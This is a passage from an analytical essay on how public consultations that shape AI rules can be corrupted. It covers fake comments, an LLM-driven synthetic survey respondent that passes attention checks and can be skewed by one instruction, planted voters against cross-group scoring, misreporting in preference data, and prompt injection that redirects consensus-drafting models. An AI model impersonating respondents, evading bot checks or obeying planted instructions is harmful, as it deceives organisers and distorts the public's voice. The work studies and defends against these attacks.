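The apparent honesty of past panels is weak evidence that more powerful ones would resist corruption. Landa and Pevnick point out that deliberative polls have no binding power, so there is little reason to corrupt them. They expect members to become less trustworthy as their decisions gain authority, and would prefer the public to treat a panel's conclusions as useful but nonbinding information.

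The lottery makes a better test possible. Researchers could compare members of the Swiss AI panel, for example, with the 137 volunteers who did not get a seat, as long as they corrected for the unequal chances of selection. They could follow both groups for five years and record any jobs, fees or grants from companies with a stake in the result. Former members should receive more than the other volunteers if Landa and Pevnick are right, with a larger gap for more powerful panels, whereas the gap should stay close to zero if Guerrero and Abizadeh are right. The study would have to cover many panels, some with real power, because one lucrative job among 40 people could easily be a coincidence.

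Organisers could measure resistance to ordinary bribes more directly by warning all members that they might receive a fake offer, then sending fake offers to a few. The warning alone might deter some members from accepting real bribes. To test the trade-off over length of service, organisers could randomly assign members to serve for either a weekend or a year, then compare how often each group departed from the staff's suggestions and how often lobbyists contacted them.

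## False voices in open consultations and surveys

An attacker can distort an open consultation without bribing or threatening anyone, by submitting answers under invented names or the names of real people. Unless someone checks, each false identity counts as much as a genuine participant.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). The FCC received about 22 million comments. Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, investigated them and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

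An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign to make the repeal look popular. NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021) attributes 8.5 million of the fake comments to this campaign, or about 50 cents each. A college student who wanted to keep the rules sent millions of fake comments by himself. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) quotes the opening of James's report, which describes a comment in favour of repeal submitted under the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, seven years after he died.

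Lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers, did the forging for the broadband companies' campaign. Three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost. These first penalties came more than three years after the repeal. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. It also did not find that they had broken New York law, but wrote that their conduct "raises serious concerns", as Law&Crime reports. James fined more companies in 2023, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized the punishment as far too lenient.

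The fake comments made the count useless, because they outnumbered genuine ones by more than four to one and each side could point to millions of forgeries by the other. They may not have changed the decision, since the FCC had already proposed the repeal when it asked for comments. Officials can sometimes spot such campaigns by searching for repeated sentences, but a language model can now word every comment differently.

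### Emails against clean-heating rules

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not answer when the newspaper asked who had paid for the campaign.

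The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether the emails were theirs. Only five answered. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three had no knowledge of one. Even if those five were a random sample of the senders, three denials out of five would fit a true share of forgeries anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, because people who learn that a stranger used their name have more reason to reply.

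Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which CiviClick had helped to produce, and found that the named senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people in its database to get the 20,000 emails. That would be a response rate of about 4%, which is believable for a message that takes a few clicks to send. Many of the emails may therefore have come from real people who agreed to them, and their opposition would be genuine even if somebody else wrote the text. Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign but confirms that it sells AI tools for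 personalising messages. A Sierra Club adviser told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial.

The denial matters less than whether the senders consented. An email sent in someone's name without their consent uses a false identity, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Even with consent, AI-written letters can mislead officials, who may take 20,000 differently worded letters as a sign that 20,000 people cared enough to write one.

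Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. There was no formal investigation when Takemura wrote in 2026, and no findings appear to have come out since.

Nobody can say whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and it would have gone the other way if two board members had switched. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

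A much smaller campaign may have worked in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company paid by a business group, the Bay Area Council, sent at least 85 of the letters asking for further study. Ten of the supposed senders said they had never written. The regulator's staff took note of the opposition and recommended a one-year delay. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same period, but the council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

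Eighty-five false letters can matter when few other people write. The United Nations received 1,532 submissions for its dialogue on AI governance, so adding 85 false ones would have made them about 5% of the total. Local governments also commonly hold small consultations, and SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several American communities receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy.

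### How a synthetic respondent works

Surveys are harder to flood than open calls because the survey firm decides whom to invite. Firms also include attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch bots and people who click without reading. Westwood, who also estimated how few false answers could change an election poll, built a synthetic respondent to test whether it could pass these checks.

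One part of the program reads the survey page, including any pictures and speech, and enters the answers with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, generates the answers. Before each survey, the program draws a random persona with an age, race, education, income, political party and home state. It also records its answers so that later ones are consistent with earlier ones. For example, an 88-year-old persona reported having three children but spending no time at their sports matches, because they had grown up. A prompt of about 500 words instructs the model to answer as this person would, without advice on any particular question.

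Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks as each of 300 personas. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. He also set it tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, and it declined 97.7% of the time. When he asked it to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if a language model, it always typed 17.

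Adding one sentence to the program's instructions was enough to skew its answers. Without it, 86.3% of the personas named China as America's main military rival. After Westwood told the model never to answer negatively about China, 11.7% did. A similar sentence favouring the Republicans raised their candidate's share in a question about the 2028 election from 38.3% to 97.3%. The personas still reported about the same mix of party loyalties, so an analyst who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed the manipulation. In a survey about chatbots, someone could tell the model never to support a rule against advertising.

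The attack costs about $0.05 per completed survey. Reversing the lead in the seven election polls, all from the last week of the 2024 campaign, would have taken 10 to 52 false answers per poll, at a cost of at most $2.60 each. Westwood calculated that 55 to 97 false answers would have given the trailing candidate a lead larger than the poll's margin of error. Many surveys pay respondents, so an attacker who collected a typical fee of $1.50 would make a profit.

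The program can distort a survey without being told to. In a repeat of an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack dictatorships than democracies, it correctly identified the researchers' hypothesis about 85% of the time, and its answers fitted the hypothesis much better than real people's answers did. In a survey commissioned by an AI developer, a program like this might guess which answers the developer wants.

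To save time, Westwood took most of the answers directly from the language model, without having the program fill in the survey page. The 99.8% pass rate shows that the answers looked human, but not that the typing and mouse movements did. He also didn't try to get his program into a survey firm's list and keep it there. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that this is much harder than passing a single survey, because firms such as Prolific track accounts over time and look for groups of them that behave alike. PNAS, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the firm.

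### How common synthetic respondents are

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, published in April 2026 by researchers from Prolific and several universities, examined how often AI programs take surveys. The study covered 5,200 respondents in 13 groups, recruited from 10 platforms. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of the responses in 12 of the groups and about 16% in the other, which came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

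Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study whose detector had, in earlier tests, caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. The responses it flagged in the main study were inconsistent and showed little understanding of the questions, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that they had mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots.

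Westwood, who had declined an invitation to work on the study, objects that Prolific funded it and has a financial stake in the result, and that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't given them access to it. The second objection is more serious. If a detector finds only crude bots, there may be no sophisticated ones, or it may be missing them. The tests on known chatbots make it less likely that the detector is missing them, but provide little evidence about whether it would catch a program built specifically to evade detection.

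In a later study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made their tests public. They gave 12 possible tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail them, then kept the five that almost everyone passed and AI agents often failed. One measures typing patterns. Another hides an instruction in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see.

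| Where the respondents came from | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |

The gap between Prolific's respondents and the people tested in person could be due to chance. That supports Prolific's claim about its own respondents, but not its account of the industry as a whole. Some of the failures elsewhere must come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so the figures don't measure AI agents alone. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

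The suspicious responses changed the results when Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 from those who passed. This raised the MTurk average to 2.33, far above the 0.86 among people who answered in person. After the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the MTurk and in-person averages no longer differed significantly.

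The researchers also asked outside experts to build agents that could evade the tests. The tests always caught the six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew all five tests and could practise on them, though the designer tried to evade only four of them. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

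Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive for someone who takes surveys for money. An AI company that wants to change a result can spend more. At $6.23 each, 100 false answers would cost $623, and the price will probably fall as models improve. The company would find it harder to learn the tests in advance and get enough accounts into the survey. Researchers can change the tests each time, but somebody at the survey firm or the developer could still leak them.

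The low rates on the better platforms are good evidence that AI programs haven't overrun ordinary surveys, but much weaker evidence that a survey is safe from capture. A fraudster has a reason to take every survey that pays, while an attacker may care about only one, so checking a thousand other surveys wouldn't find him. The Collective Intelligence Project already uses Prolific for its dialogues on AI, so the answers there may one day be worth a targeted attack.

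### Real people who let a chatbot answer

Identity checks don't catch real people who ask a chatbot to write their answers for them. Estimates of how many do so vary, partly because researchers measure different things. In one sample from Prolific in 2024, 34% of respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in 2025 and reports signs that about 9% used AI or another outside source. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though people can do this for innocent reasons.

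Answers written with AI tend to resemble each other, which makes AI assistance a form of common-source influence. This is awkward in a survey on how chatbots should behave, because a developer may be collecting its own chatbot's opinions about that chatbot's rules. It can happen without an attacker, and someone who uses a chatbot to fix her grammar may still be giving her own opinion. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) finds that AI use also shows up in patterns across all of a person's answers, which may help researchers when no single answer looks suspicious.

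### Which form of mass input is most exposed

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about a chatbot's rules, opinion is evenly split, and an attacker wants to raise one side to 55%. The table compares the earlier figures for open calls and opt-in surveys with a rough figure for a probability sample.

| Form | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Open call | 111 extra answers |
| Opt-in survey | 20,000 accounts on a list of 200,000 |
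| Probability sample by post | 700,000 American households |

Open calls are the most exposed. If an opt-in firm offers its survey to whoever responds first, instead of picking people at random from its list, a fast program could do the same damage with far fewer accounts. The opt-in row also seems to cover very different firms, since Zhang and colleagues' measurements range from 6% to 41%.

An attacker can't get into a probability sample unless the organisers happen to draw an address he controls. Even if only 5% of ordinary households answer and all of his do, as the table assumes, he needs to control about one household in 180. Westwood considers samples drawn from postal addresses "likely" to be immune to his attack. *Public opinion trends in American society* similarly rates the threat as much greater when AI can sign itself up than when researchers choose the participants beforehand,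 and as almost non-existent in face-to-face interviews.

A probability sample can still be corrupted. Someone who gets a genuine invitation can let a chatbot fill in the online form, and an attacker who breaks into the survey's database can change responses without involving any households.

### Tests within the survey

Adding better tests is the cheapest defence, but they can exclude people as well as programs. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests, and some of the ones they rejected wrongly flagged more than 16% of the verified humans. Even the five good tests would remove about 24 people from a sample of 1,000 honest respondents. Westwood warns that harder puzzles would screen out people with less education and people answering in a second language.

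Some tests for fake respondents may work badly for disabled people. Screen-reading software, which many blind people use, may read out an instruction hidden in transparent text, and someone who dictates her answers won't have normal typing patterns. Organisers can reduce the harm by contacting respondents who fail a test instead of automatically deleting their answers.

### Identity checks

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* reviews these defences and finds that most research platforms ask for little proof that a participant is human. Westwood wants survey firms to be required to prove that their respondents are real people, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*. Some firms already check participants extensively. In *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), Prolific's chief executive says people must pass an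 identity document check and more than 50 others before they can take part. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes a system that requires a mobile number from a major American carrier, compares people's details with public records such as the voter file, and checks that they keep answering from the place where they registered.

These checks make it expensive to create thousands of accounts, but they can't show who fills in the survey afterwards. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* discusses the trade in MTurk accounts. An attacker could also pay real people to register and then have a program answer for them.

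Checks like Verasight's are hardest to pass for people who move often, recently arrived in the country, or don't appear in public records. They would exclude far more people from a worldwide survey, since many people have no official documents. Some people who could pass will refuse because they don't want to give their documents to a company.

Refusals to upload an identity document could distort a survey about AI as much as an attack could. Suppose 30% of the population would refuse, and 70% of them want a strict privacy rule for chatbots, compared with 50% of everyone else. True support for the rule is then 56%, but a survey with the identity check would find 50%. That 6-point error is larger than the 5 points that 100 false answers could have caused in a survey of 1,000 people. Weighting by age or education wouldn't fix it unless those traits predicted who distrusts companies with personal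 data.

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a real person who hasn't already taken part, without revealing who she is to the survey's organisers. An issuer checks each person once, for instance by scanning her iris or looking at her passport. The organisers can then detect whether the same credential is used more than once. This would answer some of the objections to identity documents, and it would suit an open call, where the main danger is one attacker sending thousands of answers.

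People could still sell or lend their credentials, or use them to submit answers written by a chatbot. A government that issues credentials to its citizens could also issue a million to people who don't exist, and the organisers of a worldwide consultation would have no easy way to tell. Credentials would exclude anyone who refuses a biometric scan, lacks a suitable phone or lives where no trusted issuer operates. Organisers could reach more people by accepting credentials from several issuers, but one person could then collect several credentials unless the issuers compared their records.

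### Follow-up contact

Organisers can ask people afterwards whether they sent the answers submitted in their name. This works best when the false answers use real people's names, because those people can deny having written them. The Southern California regulator's attempt failed mainly because it was too small. To estimate the share of forgeries to within about 10 percentage points, the regulator would have needed around 100 replies. At a 3% response rate, it would have had to write to about 3,300 people, which was feasible because it had more than 20,000 names. The estimate would still be biased if people whose names had been used without their consent were more likely to reply.

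Counting only the comments that people confirm would be a mistake. In Southern California, this rule would have excluded 170 of the 172 comments that staff checked, including any from real senders who ignored the email or took it for a scam. More people would respond if they were asked to confirm when they submitted their comments. But a confirmation link does little to stop an AI agent, which can open its own email account and click the link.

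Confirmation by a code sent by post is harder to fake. If an attacker invents a resident at a real address, the letter goes to whoever lives there, and if he uses a real person's name and address, the letter alerts that person. But posting letters is slow and costly, and it excludes people without a stable address. A commissioner could offer confirmation by post, by phone or in person at a library, and publish the results with and without the unconfirmed answers. If the two sets of results differ sharply, the commissioner can contact a random sample of the unconfirmed respondents before deciding whether to discard any answers.

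## From public answers to model training

A developer can't train a model directly on a panel's recommendations or on thousands of votes and comments. Someone first has to turn them into principles, a behaviour specification or a set of preferred responses. Even if every participant is real and honest, whoever does this can change the result without altering any votes.

The best example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team collected rules for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans, rewrote them as a constitution and trained a model on it. The team is open about the decisions it had to make itself. Nothing in its account suggests capture, but a less scrupulous team could have used each of those decisions to skew the result.

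### Who took part and what they voted on

The team recruited 1,002 adults through a survey firm and matched them to the US population by age, gender, income and region. The firm's tools did not allow matching by race.

The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Pilots without this filter drew more spam. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because a poll had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it, and they may want different rules for it.

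The team also wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable rule looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. They thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference. The published lists give this some support, because the seeds were included no more often than other statements. At least nine seeds (43%) reappear in the final constitution, some merged with other statements, compared with slightly under half of all statements. Still, the seeds contributed to about one in eight of the final principles, and a developer could use seed statements to introduce a rule it favoured.

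Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which staff cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant or unintelligible. They also reworded statements where they could. Deciding what was irrelevant took the most judgement. For example, staff removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a sound technical reason in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account could report it, and many people would want a say in whether it should. A commissioner could keep an unwelcome demand out of the vote by calling it infeasible.

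### How Polis scores agreement across groups

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own.

Polis groups people using only their votes. It places each person on a two-dimensional map, using the two directions along which the votes differ most, so that people who vote alike end up close together. It then divides the map into clusters, and in this case it found two.

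The team scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 30% of the other scores 0.27, although it would have a 60% majority overall if the groups were the same size. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then kept the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. They expected training to work better with a constitution of similar length, and matching the length also made the two models easier to compare. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. The team acknowledged that there was no "true" number of statements to aim for.

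Cross-group scoring leaves out whatever the groups disagree about. The final set included neither the seed statement that put the common good above individual rights nor the one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. People will still ask the model questions that involve this conflict, and its answers will then depend on training that the developer chose. A developer that wanted to decide for itself how the model handles divisive subjects might therefore prefer this way of scoring.

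### Merging and rewording

Three people merged similar statements, first independently and then by consensus, so that an idea would not get extra weight in training just because several participants had submitted it. But they also affected the weights by deciding which statements expressed the same idea. They merged 13 statements about honesty and reliability into eight, ten about objectivity into four, and three about racism and sexism into one. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless".

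Merging can also change a statement's meaning. One participant wrote that AI should only be used as a tool for good, which is a rule for its users. Staff combined this with two other statements into a principle that the AI should be oriented towards the good, which applies to the model instead.

Staff then reworded each statement to begin "Choose the response that…", because the training method requires a model to choose between two responses. This turned absolute rules into comparisons. "AI should never control humans" became part of an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which a model can follow even when both responses are bad. Participants had voted only on the original statements.

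Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the 75 resulting principles beside the company's own 58. Some of the 75 are very vague, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient". Vague statements do well in cross-group scoring because people who disagree about what is acceptable can still agree that a chatbot should be acceptable.

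### How the resulting model compared

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well as the other at language understanding (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). It showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. But its answers to opinion poll questions matched Americans' answers slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. The team think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which fits the public's many requests for impartiality.

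People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful. The difference in harm was barely statistically significant, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it isn't clear which model people rated less harmful.

One principle was to choose the "least scary" response. When the team asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused, while the other model told one. The people who voted for this principle may have had threats in mind rather than ghost stories. They had not seen examples of how a principle would change a model's behaviour.

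The team trained both models on the same set of harmful prompts, and later thought that prompts chosen to fit the public's principles might have worked better. Choosing prompts also required judgement, because a principle about disabled users has little effect if few training prompts involve disability. The team also had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution.

### Planted voters

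Cross-group scoring is harder to attack with large numbers of votes than a simple majority, because extra votes from the side that already agrees barely change the score. But an attacker can create accounts that vote like the opposing group on everything except the target statement.

Suppose 200 real people form two equal groups, and a statement needs a score of 0.723. Rule 1 is popular mainly in group A, while Rule 2 is popular in both.

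| Votes | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, real voters only | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.570 | Fails |
| With 68 planted supporters in group A | 163 of 168 | 60 of 100 | 0.582 | Fails |
| With 68 planted supporters in group B | 95 of 100 | 128 of 168 | 0.724 | Passes |
| Rule 2, real voters only | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.810 | Passes |
| With 13 planted opponents in group B | 90 of 100 | 90 of 113 | 0.717 | Fails |

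An attacker needs only 13 planted voters to block Rule 2, but would need 160 just to force a tie under majority rule. Like a panel's supermajority rule, cross-group scoring lets a minority block a proposal. The two groups count equally whatever their size, so an attacker would do best to join the smaller one. If enough planted accounts voted alike, Polis might identify them as a third group, whose opposition could pull any score towards zero.

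These numbers are realistic for a consultation of this size. Participants in the 2023 exercise cast 38,252 votes, so the average statement on the final list received at most about 140 votes. An attacker would still have had to get false identities past the survey firm.

Researchers have studied such attacks in most detail on Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes. It used majority rule until March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). X now uses a different formula from Polis's for a similar purpose. It models each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's leniency, the note's helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint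 term accounts for most of the support. X publishes a note only if its estimated helpfulness exceeds a threshold.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could fake agreement between opposing sides. Using a copy of the system, the researchers, from Stanford and X, had 100 simulated accounts each rate 100 existing notes from an assigned viewpoint. The algorithm placed these accounts across most of the range of real users. The researchers calculated that fewer than ten ratings from suitably placed accounts could have got up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness published, for about $30 per note. The same number of ratings could not have done this for any note that raters had clearly judged unhelpful.

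The calculation covers only the core formula. X has other safeguards, such as a search for accounts that often rate the same notes, and in response it added another that, in effect, combines mass input with random selection. X recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asks a random 1% of users, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts.

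Blocking may be a bigger problem on Community Notes, too. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters voted down every helpful note, none got through. The system normally removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but by then the bad raters had shifted the consensus. In real data, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that published notes disappeared partly because of negative ratings from a small group whose views differed from those of the notes' other raters. Those raters may have been sincere, and the formula cannot distinguish sincere ratings from manipulation.

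### Misreporting in preference data

People who supply preference data compare responses rather than vote on rules. But An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the usual way of pooling comparisons from people who disagree amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. In a Borda count with three options, each person's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

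People who know this can gain by lying. Suppose 52 people prefer response A, then B, then C, while 48 prefer B, then A, then C. A wins by 152 points to 148. If five of the 48 falsely rank A last, A drops to 147 points and B wins with 148. In a straight vote between A and B, the same lie would not change the result.

Whoever selects the responses has even more power. In the same example, the developer could add a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below B. With four options, the favourite gets three points, and B now beats A by 248 points to 204, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. Adding near-copies of an option can decide the outcome, and few contributors would notice.

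*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, a single dishonest contributor can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, the contributor exaggerates a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

With *k* contributors, any method that always makes honesty the best strategy can do *k* times worse than the best possible result. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting. If lying never helps a contributor, the method must either follow one particular person or choose between two options fixed in advance.

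One partial solution is to use medians. If five people rate how cautious a chatbot should be as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, both the average and the median are 4. If the person who wants 6 says 10 instead, the average rises to 4.8 but the median stays at 4. The proposed method estimates what each person wants and takes the median for each feature of a response. It makes lying nearly pointless only if developers can adjust the features independently and have enough varied data from each person. These are mathematical results about what could happen, and they don't measure how often contributors lie.

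### Instructions planted in comments

Organisers increasingly use language models to summarise comments or draft a statement that a group can agree on. A participant can then use a comment to instruct the model to favour one view or ignore the others.

Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested this with opinions from a British experiment in which groups of about five people discussed public policy. For 62 questions, they replaced one person's opinion with a planted instruction and asked three small language models to write a consensus statement. They then checked whether the statement still took the same side.

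All three models were vulnerable to planted text, especially when the group was evenly divided. Text that sounded like an order or a point of procedure tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, though results varied widely.

Gudiño and colleagues then built a defence. Its detector flagged over 99% of the planted texts and none of the genuine opinions. The system also reduced each comment to a position and a short list of reasons, and the researchers trained the drafting model to reflect the balance of positions. This largely stopped the model from reversing a group's view when the group clearly leaned one way. When opinion was balanced, the model still often reported agreement or disagreement that didn't exist, even without an attack.

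The study did not test larger models, which may be harder to fool. Its attackers also did not adapt their texts to get past the detector, as a determined attacker would. The planted text was one of only a few comments, whereas a large consultation has thousands. Those extra comments may not protect the consultation, because a model that obeys a planted instruction isn't weighing it against the other comments.

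A panel that uses a model to draft its text is also exposed, though its members can read the draft and object. In mass input, often only the organisers see both the comments and the summary. Gudiño and colleagues suggest letting participants choose between several summaries, or summarising small groups first so that one comment can corrupt only a small part of the result.

### Slogans and lobbying

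Free-text answers can also mislead without any hidden instructions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people stating their values this way often write slogans such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police". A slogan may stand for a considered position or just show which side someone is on, and whoever interprets it can choose the meaning. Edelman and colleagues also expect lobbying, because almost any phrase can go into a constitution.

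They support this mainly with argument and examples. In the 2023 exercise, voting filtered out at least one politically charged statement, that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), because too few people agreed with it. Voting does less to stop slogans that everyone likes but understands differently. If an industry group got its supporters to submit "The AI should support innovation", both sides might agree, and the developer could later cite it as a reason to drop a safety rule.

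Edelman, Klingefjord and colleagues describe an alternative method that Klingefjord helped develop. In an interview, a language model asks people what they would pay attention to when deciding how to respond to a hard case, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot about abortion. Someone might name kindness or compassion rather than "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

Replacing a slogan with the value behind it may reveal what people care about, but someone still has to decide what counts as a value. For some people, "pro-life" is a sincere moral conviction, and a method that replaces it with "compassion" changes their answer.

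### When the commissioner is the captor

A developer that commissions its own consultation can choose which answers to use. About half of the ideas in the 2023 public constitution were already in Anthropic's own constitution. With that much overlap, a developer could announce that it had adopted half of the public's ideas without changing its constitution.

A developer may adopt recommendations that match what it had already planned, so the share it adopts is a poor measure of the public's influence. A better measure is the number it adopts that conflict with its plans. Outsiders can count these only if the developer publishes its own draft before the consultation starts.

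Vague wording lets a developer accept a recommendation without following it. Suppose a panel recommends that a chatbot never favour its developer's products. The developer could rewrite this as a principle that product suggestions should be "appropriate", which almost any behaviour would satisfy.

The developer could also adopt a clear principle, publicise it, and quietly reverse it in a later model. It could do this without editing the constitution, by adding training data that contradicts the principle. Users might notice that the chatbot had changed, but they could hardly tell whether the change was deliberate, accidental or a side effect of some other improvement.

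### What outsiders can check

Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code they used to create the constitution, so anyone can recalculate the scores, check which statements reached the cut-off, or try a different cut-off or number of groups. If a principle is included under every reasonable variation, the staff's choice of settings did not determine its inclusion. The developer should have to explain its settings when a principle appears only under them.

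The data cannot prove that the voters were real, and recalculating scores does not show whether staff merged statements fairly. The team's published table of merged statements also mistakenly repeats two statements about asking users for clarification under the heading "Diversity", so readers can't see which statements the diversity principle came from. This looks like a copying error, but it shows why organisers should publish a complete record linking each principle to its sources, with a reason for every statement they removed.

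Publishing data can also help attackers. Community Notes releases its ratings after 48 hours, and Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use them to build a model of the scoring system for $20 or less. A consultation with a closing date can avoid this problem by publishing its data only after voting ends.

A developer that must give reasons for rejecting recommendations, as the parliament in Ostbelgien must, commits itself to claims that others can test, although the requirement cannot guarantee that the reasons are sincere. If the developer rejects a proposal as technically impossible and sells a product that does the same thing a year later, critics can point to the contradiction.

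The training itself is harder to check because outsiders seldom have the data or computing power to repeat it, but they can test the finished model. For each principle the developer adopts, an independent body could write prompts that a model following the principle should answer differently from one that doesn't, as with the request for a scary story. Running the same prompts on every new release would reveal an unannounced reversal, though not whether anyone intended it. The body would have to keep some prompts secret, because the developer could otherwise train the model to pass the test.

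To find out whether a principle changed a model's behaviour, an auditor would need two models trained in the same way but with different constitutions, as Huang and colleagues had, and only the developer can provide them.

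## What persuasive AI changes

An attacker who can change people's minds before they answer doesn't need false identities, bribes or a friendly drafter. Each persuasive conversation used to require a skilled person. A language model can hold thousands at once, and researchers have now measured how much these conversations change people's views.

### How strongly chatbots persuade

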